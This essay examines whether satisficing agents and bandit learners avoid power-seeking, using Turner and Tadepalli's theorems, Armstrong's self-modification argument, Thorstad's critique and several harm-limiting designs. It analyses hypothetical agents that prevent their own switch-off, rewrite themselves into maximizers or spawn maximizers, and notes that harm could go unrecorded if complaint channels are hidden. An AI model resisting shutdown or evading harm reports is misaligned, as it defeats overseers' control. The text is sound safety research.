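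If visitors who arrive after shutdown don't count, a learner can stop adding to its regret by switching itself off. It can only learn about pages A and B by showing them to visitors, which risks more regret. A learner that minimized its expected satisficing regret would therefore switch itself off at once, unless it already knew an acceptable page. A learner that maximized presses would stay on to collect more. This choice doesn't arise in papers on satisficing bandits, because the number of plays doesn't depend on what the learner does.

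### Counting the ways to survive

We need a different kind of result to see what a threshold does when choices have lasting consequences. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) begins with a position in the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can end up with a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose the three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

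If the ghost has the reward of 10, a maximizer goes to the ghost and dies. If we swap the ghost's reward with the cherry's, it goes for the cherry, and if we swap it with the apple's, it goes for the apple. Each arrangement of rewards that leads to death therefore has two counterparts that lead to survival, so the maximizer survives in four of the six possible arrangements.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever the rule favors the first set, a particular swap of the rewards among outcomes makes it favor the second. If n different swaps do this, and no two of them ever produce the same arrangement of rewards, then at least n times as many arrangements make the rule favor the second set as the first. The second set is usually the larger one, and an agent often has to stay alive to reach it. They describe this as seeking power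 because an agent that dies, as in Pac-Man, has no options left.

An agent doesn't have to maximize reward to survive in most arrangements. One that seeks the lowest reward also survives in four of the six. The table shows whether a Pac-Man with a good-enough goal tends to survive by comparing a maximizer with agents that choose with equal probability among the outcomes that meet a threshold.

| Rule | Survival more likely | Equal chances | Death more likely | Chance of survival, averaged over all six |
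|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest reward | 4 arrangements | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Pick among rewards of at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pick among rewards of at least 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The paper uses a threshold of 3 as an example. According to the caption, survival is favored over death in two thirds of the arrangements, but by the paper's numbers it is favored in only one third and tied in the rest. The theorem still holds because death is never favored.

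The last column is the same in every row because these rules depend only on an outcome's reward, not on what the outcome is. Across all the ways of assigning the rewards, each rule therefore chooses each of the three outcomes equally often, and two of them involve survival. Lowering the threshold changes how the risk of death is spread across those assignments, but not the average risk.

A good-enough target can make an agent less likely to accept shutdown. If designers give shutdown the highest reward among an agent's hundred possible outcomes, a maximizer always accepts it. But if shutdown is one of fifty outcomes that meet the threshold, an agent that picks evenly among them accepts shutdown only one time in fifty.

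### Which good-enough rules the result covers

The proof covers only one form of satisficing, where the agent picks uniformly at random from all options whose expected reward is at least a fixed threshold. If no option meets the threshold, the definition gives every option probability zero and doesn't specify what the agent does, whereas SAT-UCB starts to maximize.

For quantilizers, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result only when the trusted distribution gives every option equal probability. They conjecture that it also holds when each option in the larger set is at least as probable as each option in the smaller one.

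A trusted distribution that favors shutdown falls outside both the proof and the conjecture. Suppose it gives shutdown a 90% chance and each of two other outcomes a 5% chance, as might happen if the designers modeled it on an employee who nearly always stops when told to. A quantilizer that picks from the top half accepts shutdown at least 80% of the time, even if shutdown has the lowest reward. The trusted distribution produces this result, and the limit on optimization only keeps the agent close to that distribution.

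The order of search can have a similar effect. A satisficer of Simon's kind might always consider shutdown first and accept it if its reward is at least 3. With the Pac-Man rewards, it would accept death in four of the six arrangements. The proof doesn't cover this agent, because the agent treats shutdown differently from the other outcomes whatever their rewards are.

A more general theorem in the same paper covers every rule that depends only on the expected rewards of the options. It applies even to agents that must hit a target exactly, if they break ties evenly, so penalizing an overshoot doesn't avoid the result. The planning agent of Dima and colleagues can avoid it, but only when its designers add criteria based on something other than the expected total.

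### The bandit case, and what it leaves out

Turner and Tadepalli also apply their definition to a bandit. A learner has five arms with fixed, noise-free rewards and 100 trials. It mostly plays the arm that looks best and, with a small probability ε, tries another. At the end it settles on the arm with the highest reward it has seen. If one arm is best, the chance that it settles there is at least

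1 − (1 − ε/4)^100

When ε is 0.1, this is about 92%. The learner is provably retargetable from the first arm to the other four, so it favors those four under at least four times as many reward settings as it favors the first arm.

This learner is a maximizer, and the paper has no similar analysis of a satisficing learner that is still finding out its rewards. The satisficing proof would apply to a learner that already knew its rewards and chose among the acceptable arms with equal probability.

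In the help-page example, the result means only that if the company shuffled the five averages among the pages, the learner would usually end up on a page other than A. The learner gains no power by this, since B, C, D and E give it no more options than A does. Turner and Tadepalli write that retargetability over actions rather than final outcomes "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful".

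Rewarding actions and rewarding final outcomes can lead to opposite predictions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose the character dies unless it climbs down the ladder. If rewards are assigned to actions, most reward settings favor one of the other four, and the character dies. If rewards are assigned to final outcomes, most reward settings favor an outcome that only a living character can reach, so the agent climbs down. The prediction therefore depends on what the designers reward, and for most practical tasks they reward results.

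A training method's retargetability also depends on what it can learn. DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, can't learn to leave the first room of the game, so no reward placed elsewhere can draw it out. Such a reward probably could draw out Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better. Writing in 2022, Turner and Tadepalli thought that agents of the time didn't resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complex behavior, and that better training methods would be more retargetable. They label much of this speculation.

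A learner with a good-enough target that stops exploring early might never discover how to gain power. Small networks gave the same protection in the traffic experiments of Pan and colleagues. The protection lasts only as long as the learner doesn't come across the strategy. SAT-RL wouldn't have it at all, because it tries every action in every state before it settles.

### Does a satisficer want to become a maximizer?

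The best-known argument against satisficers concerns agents that can rewrite their own programs. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes an agent that is content once its expected reward reaches a set level. With a target of nine paperclips, for example, it is content when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. His argument goes as follows:

1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected reward, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So the expected reward is at least as high if the agent is a maximizer.
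2. If the satisficer has some strategy for reaching its target, it can therefore also reach the target by turning into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to that.
3. If the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier way.

Armstrong concludes that unless designers carefully rule this out, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

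The first two steps show that the satisficer may become a maximizer, but not that it has a reason to, because making ten paperclips and stopping also meets the target. One reader asked why a satisficer whose expected reward was already high enough wouldn't be content to stay as it was. Armstrong answered that staying might not meet the target, since an agent content merely to remain a satisficer would never get anything done. But an agent can remain a satisficer and still make paperclips.

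The third step gives the agent a motive only if effort matters to it. Under Armstrong's definition, effort doesn't matter, because all actions that meet the target are equally good. Effort does play a part for Simon's satisficer, because its search could well find a simple option such as "rewrite yourself" before a complicated plan.

A reader's comment on the post describes a case where a satisficer does have an incentive to change. Sally, whose target is an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the nine, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally has to become a maximizer before the toss to meet her target.

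The example works because she can meet her target only by maximizing. If her chance of winning were 70%, she would expect 8.7 paperclips as a satisficer and 9.4 as a maximizer. She would still have to change, but only by refusing the nine paperclips about 43% of the time. If she wanted only 8.5, she would have no reason to change even with a fair coin. As with the choice of arms, a satisficer becomes a maximizer only if no strategy but the best one can meet the target.

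Sally also needs to rewrite herself only because she chooses one step at a time. An agent that picks a whole strategy at the start and sticks to it could decide to refuse the first offer. Armstrong concludes that such an agent would behave as a maximizer from the start in many situations. That is true of Sally's original game, but another reader pointed out that the agent still has a choice when several strategies meet the target.

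Even a satisficer that never changes itself can do damage. It might build a maximizer to gather resources, and the maximizer might carry on after the satisficer had reached its target. Because the satisficer's target is an average, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would also meet a target of ten. Its goal doesn't require either choice, but it doesn't rule them out.

### When too much counts as a miss

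An agent has a reason not to become an ordinary maximizer if its target is also an upper limit. For example, one reader proposed a goal worth 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A maximizer would make far more than 11, so an agent with this goal would score 0 by becoming one. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* cites Armstrong's argument as the reason for developing agents that aim at an exact expected total.

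A good-enough target removes the incentive to use power to exceed the target, but power can also help the agent avoid falling short. For example, the agent that buys paper for an office has a supplier that sells at most two boxes a week, so it can buy at most 104 in a year. If there is a 10% chance that the staff will switch it off halfway through the year, when it has bought at most 52, and it accepts this risk, the highest average it can reach is 0.9 × 104 + 0.1 × 52 = 98.8 boxes.

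| Goal | Does the agent need to prevent the switch-off? |
|---|---|
| An average of 95 boxes | No. It can buy 52 by midyear and about 100 in all if it stays on. |
| An average of 104 boxes | Yes, unless it finds another supplier. |
| The highest possible chance of 90 to 100 boxes | Yes. Otherwise it misses the range one year in ten. |

The limit on overshooting doesn't affect any of these answers. If the target is an average with some slack, the agent can accept being switched off, but it can also prevent the switch-off and buy exactly 95 boxes. If the target is barely achievable, the agent must gain power, either by controlling its own off switch or by getting more suppliers. And if the agent wants to be as sure as possible of meeting its target, it has reason to remove any risk of being switched off too early.

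An agent told to buy 95 boxes of paper loses nothing if it is switched off after buying them. But if it must keep 95 boxes in stock, it has a lasting reason to stay on and protect them from theft, and a limit of 100 boxes doesn't weaken that reason.

Armstrong tried to define a satisficer that also keeps its expected reward from ever falling below the target, but couldn't make it work. He found that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, since without new information its expectation could never fall. This is an odd kind of safety, because the agent gives up power but also stops watching for things that could go wrong. It also works only because the goal is about the agent's own estimate. If the goal were the actual number of boxes, blinding itself wouldn't help.

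### From counting to prediction

The counting results show that most arrangements of rewards favor outcomes that require survival. They would predict how trained systems behave only if training picked among the possible arrangements roughly evenly, and Thorstad doubts that they can support such predictions. His objections concern the 2021 theorems about maximizers, but they also apply to the later results on satisficers, which use the same kind of counting.

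Thorstad first argues that the theorems concern the wrong claim. The worry is that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. The theorems show that agents tend to keep their options open, and "power" in this sense means only being well placed to reach one's goals, whatever those are. An agent could seek that kind of power to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they gave little argument for this. Citing Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave the agent fewer others to interact with.

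His second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge number of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. Dreamland then contains more outcomes than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most arrangements of rewards favor going there. If we believe this, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we instead think an agent would see these states as similar and value them similarly, then we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either.

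A partial answer is to count outcomes as different only if a realistic reward function could assign them different rewards. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples from Montezuma's Revenge, the reward depends only on which items the character is carrying. A thousand ways of counting sheep empty-handed would then earn the same reward and have no more weight than one. This removes the Dreamland problem, but the conclusion now depends on which features the designers reward, and they could include a feature such as obeying the off switch.

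The third objection is that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not on rearranged versions of them. In Thorstad's example, shutdown is worth 3 to the agent, each state in one room is worth 2 and each state in another room is worth 1, so the agent prefers to be shut down. Swapping two of the values would make it prefer one of the rooms, but that matters only if training could easily have produced the swapped values, and the theorem doesn't address whether it could.

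Turner and Tadepalli anticipate some of this. Their definition of retargetability allows designers to consider only a limited set of reward settings, as long as the set also contains the swapped settings. They also say that their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking agents, and that the results are no cause for concern if the AI's goals match human interests or if its decisions aren't retargetable. They acknowledge that they are speculating when they suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals into a capable agent. None of this establishes how likely training is to produce each setting, which a prediction would need.

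Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent and what it will do. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A satisficer whose target leaves some slack doesn't need power, so even a weak second goal of this kind could be enough to stop it from seeking power. A maximizer would weigh that goal against everything it stood to gain. But a learner with one threshold on one reward has no such second goal.

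## Can a good-enough learner be redesigned to limit harm?

A good-enough learner can choose any arm that meets its reward threshold. Designers can make it safer by giving it a second goal for choosing among those arms, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this. Designers have to supply something the threshold doesn't contain, such as reports of harm or an option they already trust.

To compare them, suppose the company also counts complaints. Page D's instructions erase some visitors' saved settings, and page E's window annoys people.

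| Page | Average reward (share who press) | Share who complain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.30 |

### Ranking the pages by a second measure

Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, studied learners that receive several rewards at each play and rank them by priority. One of their examples is radiation therapy, where covering the tumor matters more than sparing the organs near it. An arm with any advantage on the first reward ranks higher, and the second reward only decides between arms that tie exactly on the first.

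This rule leads to extreme choices on the help pages. If presses come first, the best page is E, and complaints never affect the choice. If complaints come first, the best page is A, which gets one fewer complaint per 100 visitors than C but solves the problem for only 20% of visitors.

Exact ties also make the ranking hard to learn, because the learner can't prove that two pages have the same average, however many visitors it observes. Hüyük and Tekin therefore mostly assume that the learner knows roughly how well the best arm does on each measure. Without this knowledge, their regret bound grows as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, faster than the √T that standard bandit algorithms achieve.

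A version in their appendix suits the company better. The designer sets a threshold for every measure, and an arm is acceptable only if it meets them all. Suppose the company wants at least 60% of visitors to press and at least 95% not to complain. The algorithm, called NOM-LEX, works as follows, where n is the number of times the learner has shown a page:

1. Show every page once.
2. List the pages whose running average on each measure is above its threshold minus √(4 ln n / n).
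3. If the list contains any pages, show one of them at random. Otherwise, show every page once more. Then go back to step 2.

Only C meets both thresholds, so the learner ends on C. Hüyük and Tekin prove that if some arm is acceptable on every measure, satisficing regret on each measure stays below a constant. The learner drops a page as soon as it clearly fails on one measure, so it would drop E after about 380 visitors because of its complaints. With only the threshold for presses, it would never drop E.

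D's complaint rate is closer to the limit, at 5 points above it, and the learner would need about 15,400 visitors to rule D out, roughly 1,500 of whom would complain. If no page met both thresholds, the list would usually be empty and the learner would keep showing all five pages in turn, so one visitor in five would see E.

A second measure can also speed up learning about the first. In simulations with three arms and 100,000 plays, NOM-LEX lost 285 on the first measure when one arm was much worse than the others on the second. A version that ignored the second measure lost 706. In two other settings, where the second measure helped less, NOM-LEX lost 1,210 and 4,450, though the results varied widely between runs.

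NOM-LEX picks at random among the acceptable pages, so with a complaint limit of 15% it would show C and D equally often. A company that wants the acceptable page with the fewest complaints could modify SAT-UCB to show the page with the lowest complaint rate so far among those whose running average meets the threshold. Michel and colleagues' constant bound would still hold. With a threshold of 0.60, the learner would usually settle on C, although it could stay on D if C's first visitor complained.

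### A fixed budget for harm

NOM-LEX judges each page separately and doesn't limit the total number of complaints, but a budget does. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, extended SELECT to problems where each play uses up some of a limited resource. Their examples are computing power for a cloud service and a retailer's purchasing funds, but an allowance of complaints can be treated as such a resource too. Suppose the company allows 5,000 complaints from 100,000 visitors. If the learner always showed E, it would use up this allowance after about 16,700 visitors, and the rest would get a blank page.

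A budget can make a learner's satisficing regret exceed its ordinary regret, which never happens without a budget if the threshold is reachable. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one arm earns 1 and uses 1 unit of the resource, a blank arm earns and uses nothing, and the budget is T/2 units over T steps. The best possible average reward is therefore 0.50. A learner that alternates between the arms achieves it, so its ordinary regret is zero. But if the threshold is 0.25, each of the T/2 blank steps falls short by 0.25, and the satisficing regret is T/8.

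The total is the same as if the learner had earned 0.50 at every step, but under satisficing regret a good step doesn't make up for a bad one. This suits a service that must be adequate all the time. However, a learner that chose its arm by coin toss at each step would have far less satisficing regret, because Feng and colleagues apply the threshold to the average of the learner's mixture of arms. They use the average because there may be no single arm that is both good enough and within budget. The coin-tossing learner would fall short only if unlucky tosses used up its budget early and left it with the blank arm.

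Their algorithm, SELECTwK, starts by setting aside part of the budget, since bad luck could otherwise exhaust it early. Each round then has three steps:

1. Run a maximizing algorithm that respects the budget, average the mixtures of arms that it used, and add a small share of the blank arm. The result is the candidate.
2. Play the candidate a set number of times.
3. Keep playing it while the lower confidence bound on its reward is at least S and the upper bound on its use of each resource is within the budget per step. Otherwise, start a longer round.

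If some mixture exceeds the threshold within the budget, satisficing regret stays below a constant however long the learner runs.

With a limit of five complaints per 100 visitors, the mixture with the most presses shows C to about 89% of visitors and E to the other 11%, averaging 0.68 presses. Replacing C with E adds about 0.9 presses for each extra complaint, while replacing it with D adds only about 0.6. SELECTwK finds its candidates with a maximizing algorithm, so it tends toward this mixture and uses nearly all of the complaint budget. Showing C to everybody would also meet the threshold, with two complaints per 100.

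The complaint budget still applies when the threshold is out of reach. With S at 0.80, no mixture within the budget is good enough, and SELECTwK does about as well on ordinary regret as its maximizing algorithm. But it maximizes within the budget, whereas SAT-UCB with an unreachable threshold shows E to nearly everybody.

The guarantee needs a very long run. With a maximizing algorithm whose regret grows like √T, the formula for the reserve gives about 15,000 complaints for 100,000 visitors, three times the budget. The reserve becomes smaller than the budget only above roughly 1.1 million visitors. These constants come from the proof, and smaller ones might be enough. The method also needs a harmless blank arm. A blank help page may qualify, but a system that controls a hospital's oxygen supply has no such option.

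### Staying close to a trusted page

Some harm happens while the learner is still exploring. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to improve its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. Their learner knows a default arm with a known average reward, and its total must never fall more than a set fraction below what the default would have earned. If B is the company's current page, the condition is

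Total of the average rewards after t visitors ≥ 0.9 × 0.50 × t, for every t

The difference between the two sides is the learner's safety margin. Showing B adds 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 to it.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the page UCB1 would show. It then estimates the margin pessimistically, using the lower confidence bound of each page other than the default. If the margin would stay at zero or above, it shows UCB1's choice, and otherwise it shows B. An untried page counts as earning nothing, so the learner must show B to nine visitors before it can show another page to one visitor.

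Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB meets the condition at all times with a probability the designer chooses, such as 95%. The simplest alternative is to show B until the margin can cover everything a standard algorithm might lose, then switch to that algorithm. In this example, that can multiply worst-case regret by about 1/(0.1 × 0.50) = 20, while Conservative UCB only adds to it. Wu and colleagues also prove that some added regret is unavoidable, even if the condition has to hold only at the end.

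The protection covers measured reward, and by that measure E is the safest page to explore. After about 200 visitors to E, its lower confidence bound passes 0.45, and showing E then increases the safety margin. The learner can use that margin to try A or any other page, and it ends up showing E.

The company could apply the condition to complaints instead. If 98% of visitors to B don't complain and the learner may fall 3% below that, it can have up to about five complaints per 100 visitors. Maximizing presses under this condition gives the same mixture of C and E as the budget does. The baseline B helps the company choose the limit, but it doesn't determine which pages the learner shows.

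Later researchers extended the method. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) covers problems where the learner sees features of each case before it chooses, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) gives one framework for several kinds of bandit problem. The second paper recommends the approach for health care and investment, where losses greater than the baseline's are unacceptable.

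*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in tasks of many steps, returning to the baseline may not restore the margin at once. For example, if the learner has let the help page go out of date, returning to the regular update schedule begins with a day when nobody can see the page. The same paper explains that no one can guarantee a learner will never do worse than the baseline, so researchers have to settle for a weaker condition.

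### Blocking actions that might be harmful

A guardrail is a separate check that rejects an action if the risk of harm is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how such a check can be reliable when nobody knows the true risk. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is right. If the committee votes, the correct member may be outvoted. If it instead acts on the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the risk, but it would have to take the most far-fetched theory seriously. Their rule therefore weights each theory by how plausible the data make it:

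Cautious theory = the theory with the highest (probability given the data) × (predicted chance of harm)

The guardrail blocks an action if the cautious theory predicts a chance of harm above a set limit.

Suppose the limit is 12% and the company considers three theories about page E, that 2%, 10% or 30% of visitors will complain. It starts by treating them as equally likely and shows the page to some testers:

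| Testers, none of whom complain | Average prediction of the three theories | Cautious theory's prediction | Does the guardrail allow E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 30% | No |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | No |
| 5 | 8% | 10% | Yes |

After three testers without a complaint, a guardrail that used the average prediction would allow E, but one that used the cautious theory would still block it. After five, the cautious guardrail would wrongly allow E too. The true complaint rate is 30%, so a run of five testers without a complaint happens about one time in six. A complaint from the next visitor would be enough to block E again.

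Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the cautious theory never predicts less harm than the true one, but they don't establish how much data is enough. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed source and that the true theory is on the list with a probability above zero. They also give bounds for data that aren't independent, but these hold only with a certain probability, which is lower for tighter bounds. Weighing every theory at each decision could take an enormous amount of computing.

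The guardrail also blocks every new page before any testing, because the cautious theory predicts 30% for each of them, as the table's first row shows. Since the learner can't try these pages itself, the evidence has to come from another source, such as testers or records of similar pages.

The guardrail controls which pages are available but not how the learner chooses among them. If enough evidence has cleared A, B, C and D, a maximizer will settle on D, while a good-enough learner with a threshold of 0.60 will settle on C or D.

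### What the designers have to supply

| Design | What the designers must supply | Where the learner ends |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by presses, then complaints | Complaint reports and rough knowledge of the best averages | E |
| Rank by complaints, then presses | The same | A |
| A threshold for each measure | Complaint reports and thresholds that some page meets | C |
| SAT-UCB, choosing the fewest complaints | Complaint reports | Usually C |
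| A budget of 5 complaints per 100 visitors | Complaint reports and a harmless blank page | Mostly C, with E for about one visitor in nine |
| Stay within 10% of B's presses | A trusted page with a known average | E |
| A guardrail with a 12% limit | Evidence about complaints and a list of theories that includes the true one | D if the learner maximizes, C or D if it is good-enough |

Every design that avoids E uses complaints, and none of these papers explains how to get reliable reports of harm. Feng and colleagues assume that the learner sees how much of the resource each play uses. Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how information about harm is produced to future work, and point out that an agent might find situations where harm occurs but isn't recorded. If E's window hid the complaint form, its complaint rate would fall to zero and none of these designs would rule it out.

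### Is the threshold still useful?

If the complaint reports are accurate, the company may not need a threshold on presses. If it rules out every page with more than 5% complaints and maximizes presses among the rest, the learner ends on C, just as it does with a threshold for each measure, because the complaint limit alone excludes E. The company also avoids the risk of setting the threshold on presses too high or too low. With a 12% limit on complaints, that threshold may even make the result worse, because the learner may settle for C although D would solve the problem for five more visitors in every 100. The company might still use the threshold to save samples, but that is the bandit researchers' reason for satisficing.

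One reason to keep the threshold is that the reports will sometimes miss harm. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 pages meet the threshold, and one of those 100 is harmful and has the highest measured reward. If the guardrail fails to block the harmful page one time in ten, a maximizer will end on it 10% of the time, while a learner that picks at random among the acceptable pages will end on it only about 0.1% of the time. This protection again depends on the random choice and on harmful pages being rare. SELECT would tend toward the harmful page whenever the guardrail missed it.

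With a threshold, the company can also avoid deciding how many presses a complaint is worth. A maximizer could subtract a penalty for each complaint from the number of presses, but it would still choose E unless the penalty was at least 0.9 of a press. With a threshold of 0.60 on presses, the company can have the learner choose the page with the fewest complaints among those that meet it, which is C. Without the threshold, the learner would choose A.

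Dima and colleagues use this freedom most fully. For choosing among the actions that can meet their planning agent's target, they suggest two safety criteria that don't need reports of harm:

- Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given situation if it tried to. If an agent has two possible actions and either ends the task, the value is ln 2, or about 0.7. With a thousand such actions it is about 6.9. An agent that avoids high values stays away from situations in which a malfunction could do a lot of damage, and they relate this loosely to power-seeking.
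- Deviation from a default policy measures how far the agent departs from what people, or other agents, usually do in similar tasks.

These criteria guide choices that the target doesn't determine. For example, an agent that needs 95 boxes of paper can meet its target with or without control of its own off switch. In a bandit, disordering potential can't help the agent choose between arms, because every arm leads back to the same situation.

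Dima and colleagues advise against always choosing the action with the best safety score, because optimizing a safety measure can have unintended consequences too. They suggest choosing at random, with a probability that falls as the penalty rises:

Chance of an action ∝ exp(−β × penalty)

If the company used this rule for C, D and E, with the complaint rate as the penalty and β at 10, it would show C to 66% of visitors, D to 30% and E to 4%. A higher β would nearly eliminate E but would make the choice depend more heavily on the accuracy of the complaint reports.

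A simple criterion can also backfire in a task with many steps. Suppose an agent must buy ten boxes of paper within five days and can order up to five a day. If it always places the smallest order that keeps the target within reach, it will order nothing for three days and then five boxes on each of the last two. Dima and colleagues therefore distinguish criteria based only on the next step from those that account for the agent's later actions, and the second kind needs more computation. Disordering potential looks ahead, but calculating it requires the probability of every next state, so its accuracy depends on the agent's model of the world.

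A designer could subtract the same penalties from a maximizer's reward. The maximizer would then accept any amount of disorder, or any departure from normal behavior, in exchange for a large enough reward. If the reward is faulty, the largest rewards may be the faulty ones. An agent with a bounded target gains nothing from a reward above its target, so a high reward can't outweigh the penalty. This advantage depends on whether the agent can reach its target safely. If only a risky plan can meet the target, an agent that puts the target first will choose it whatever the penalty.
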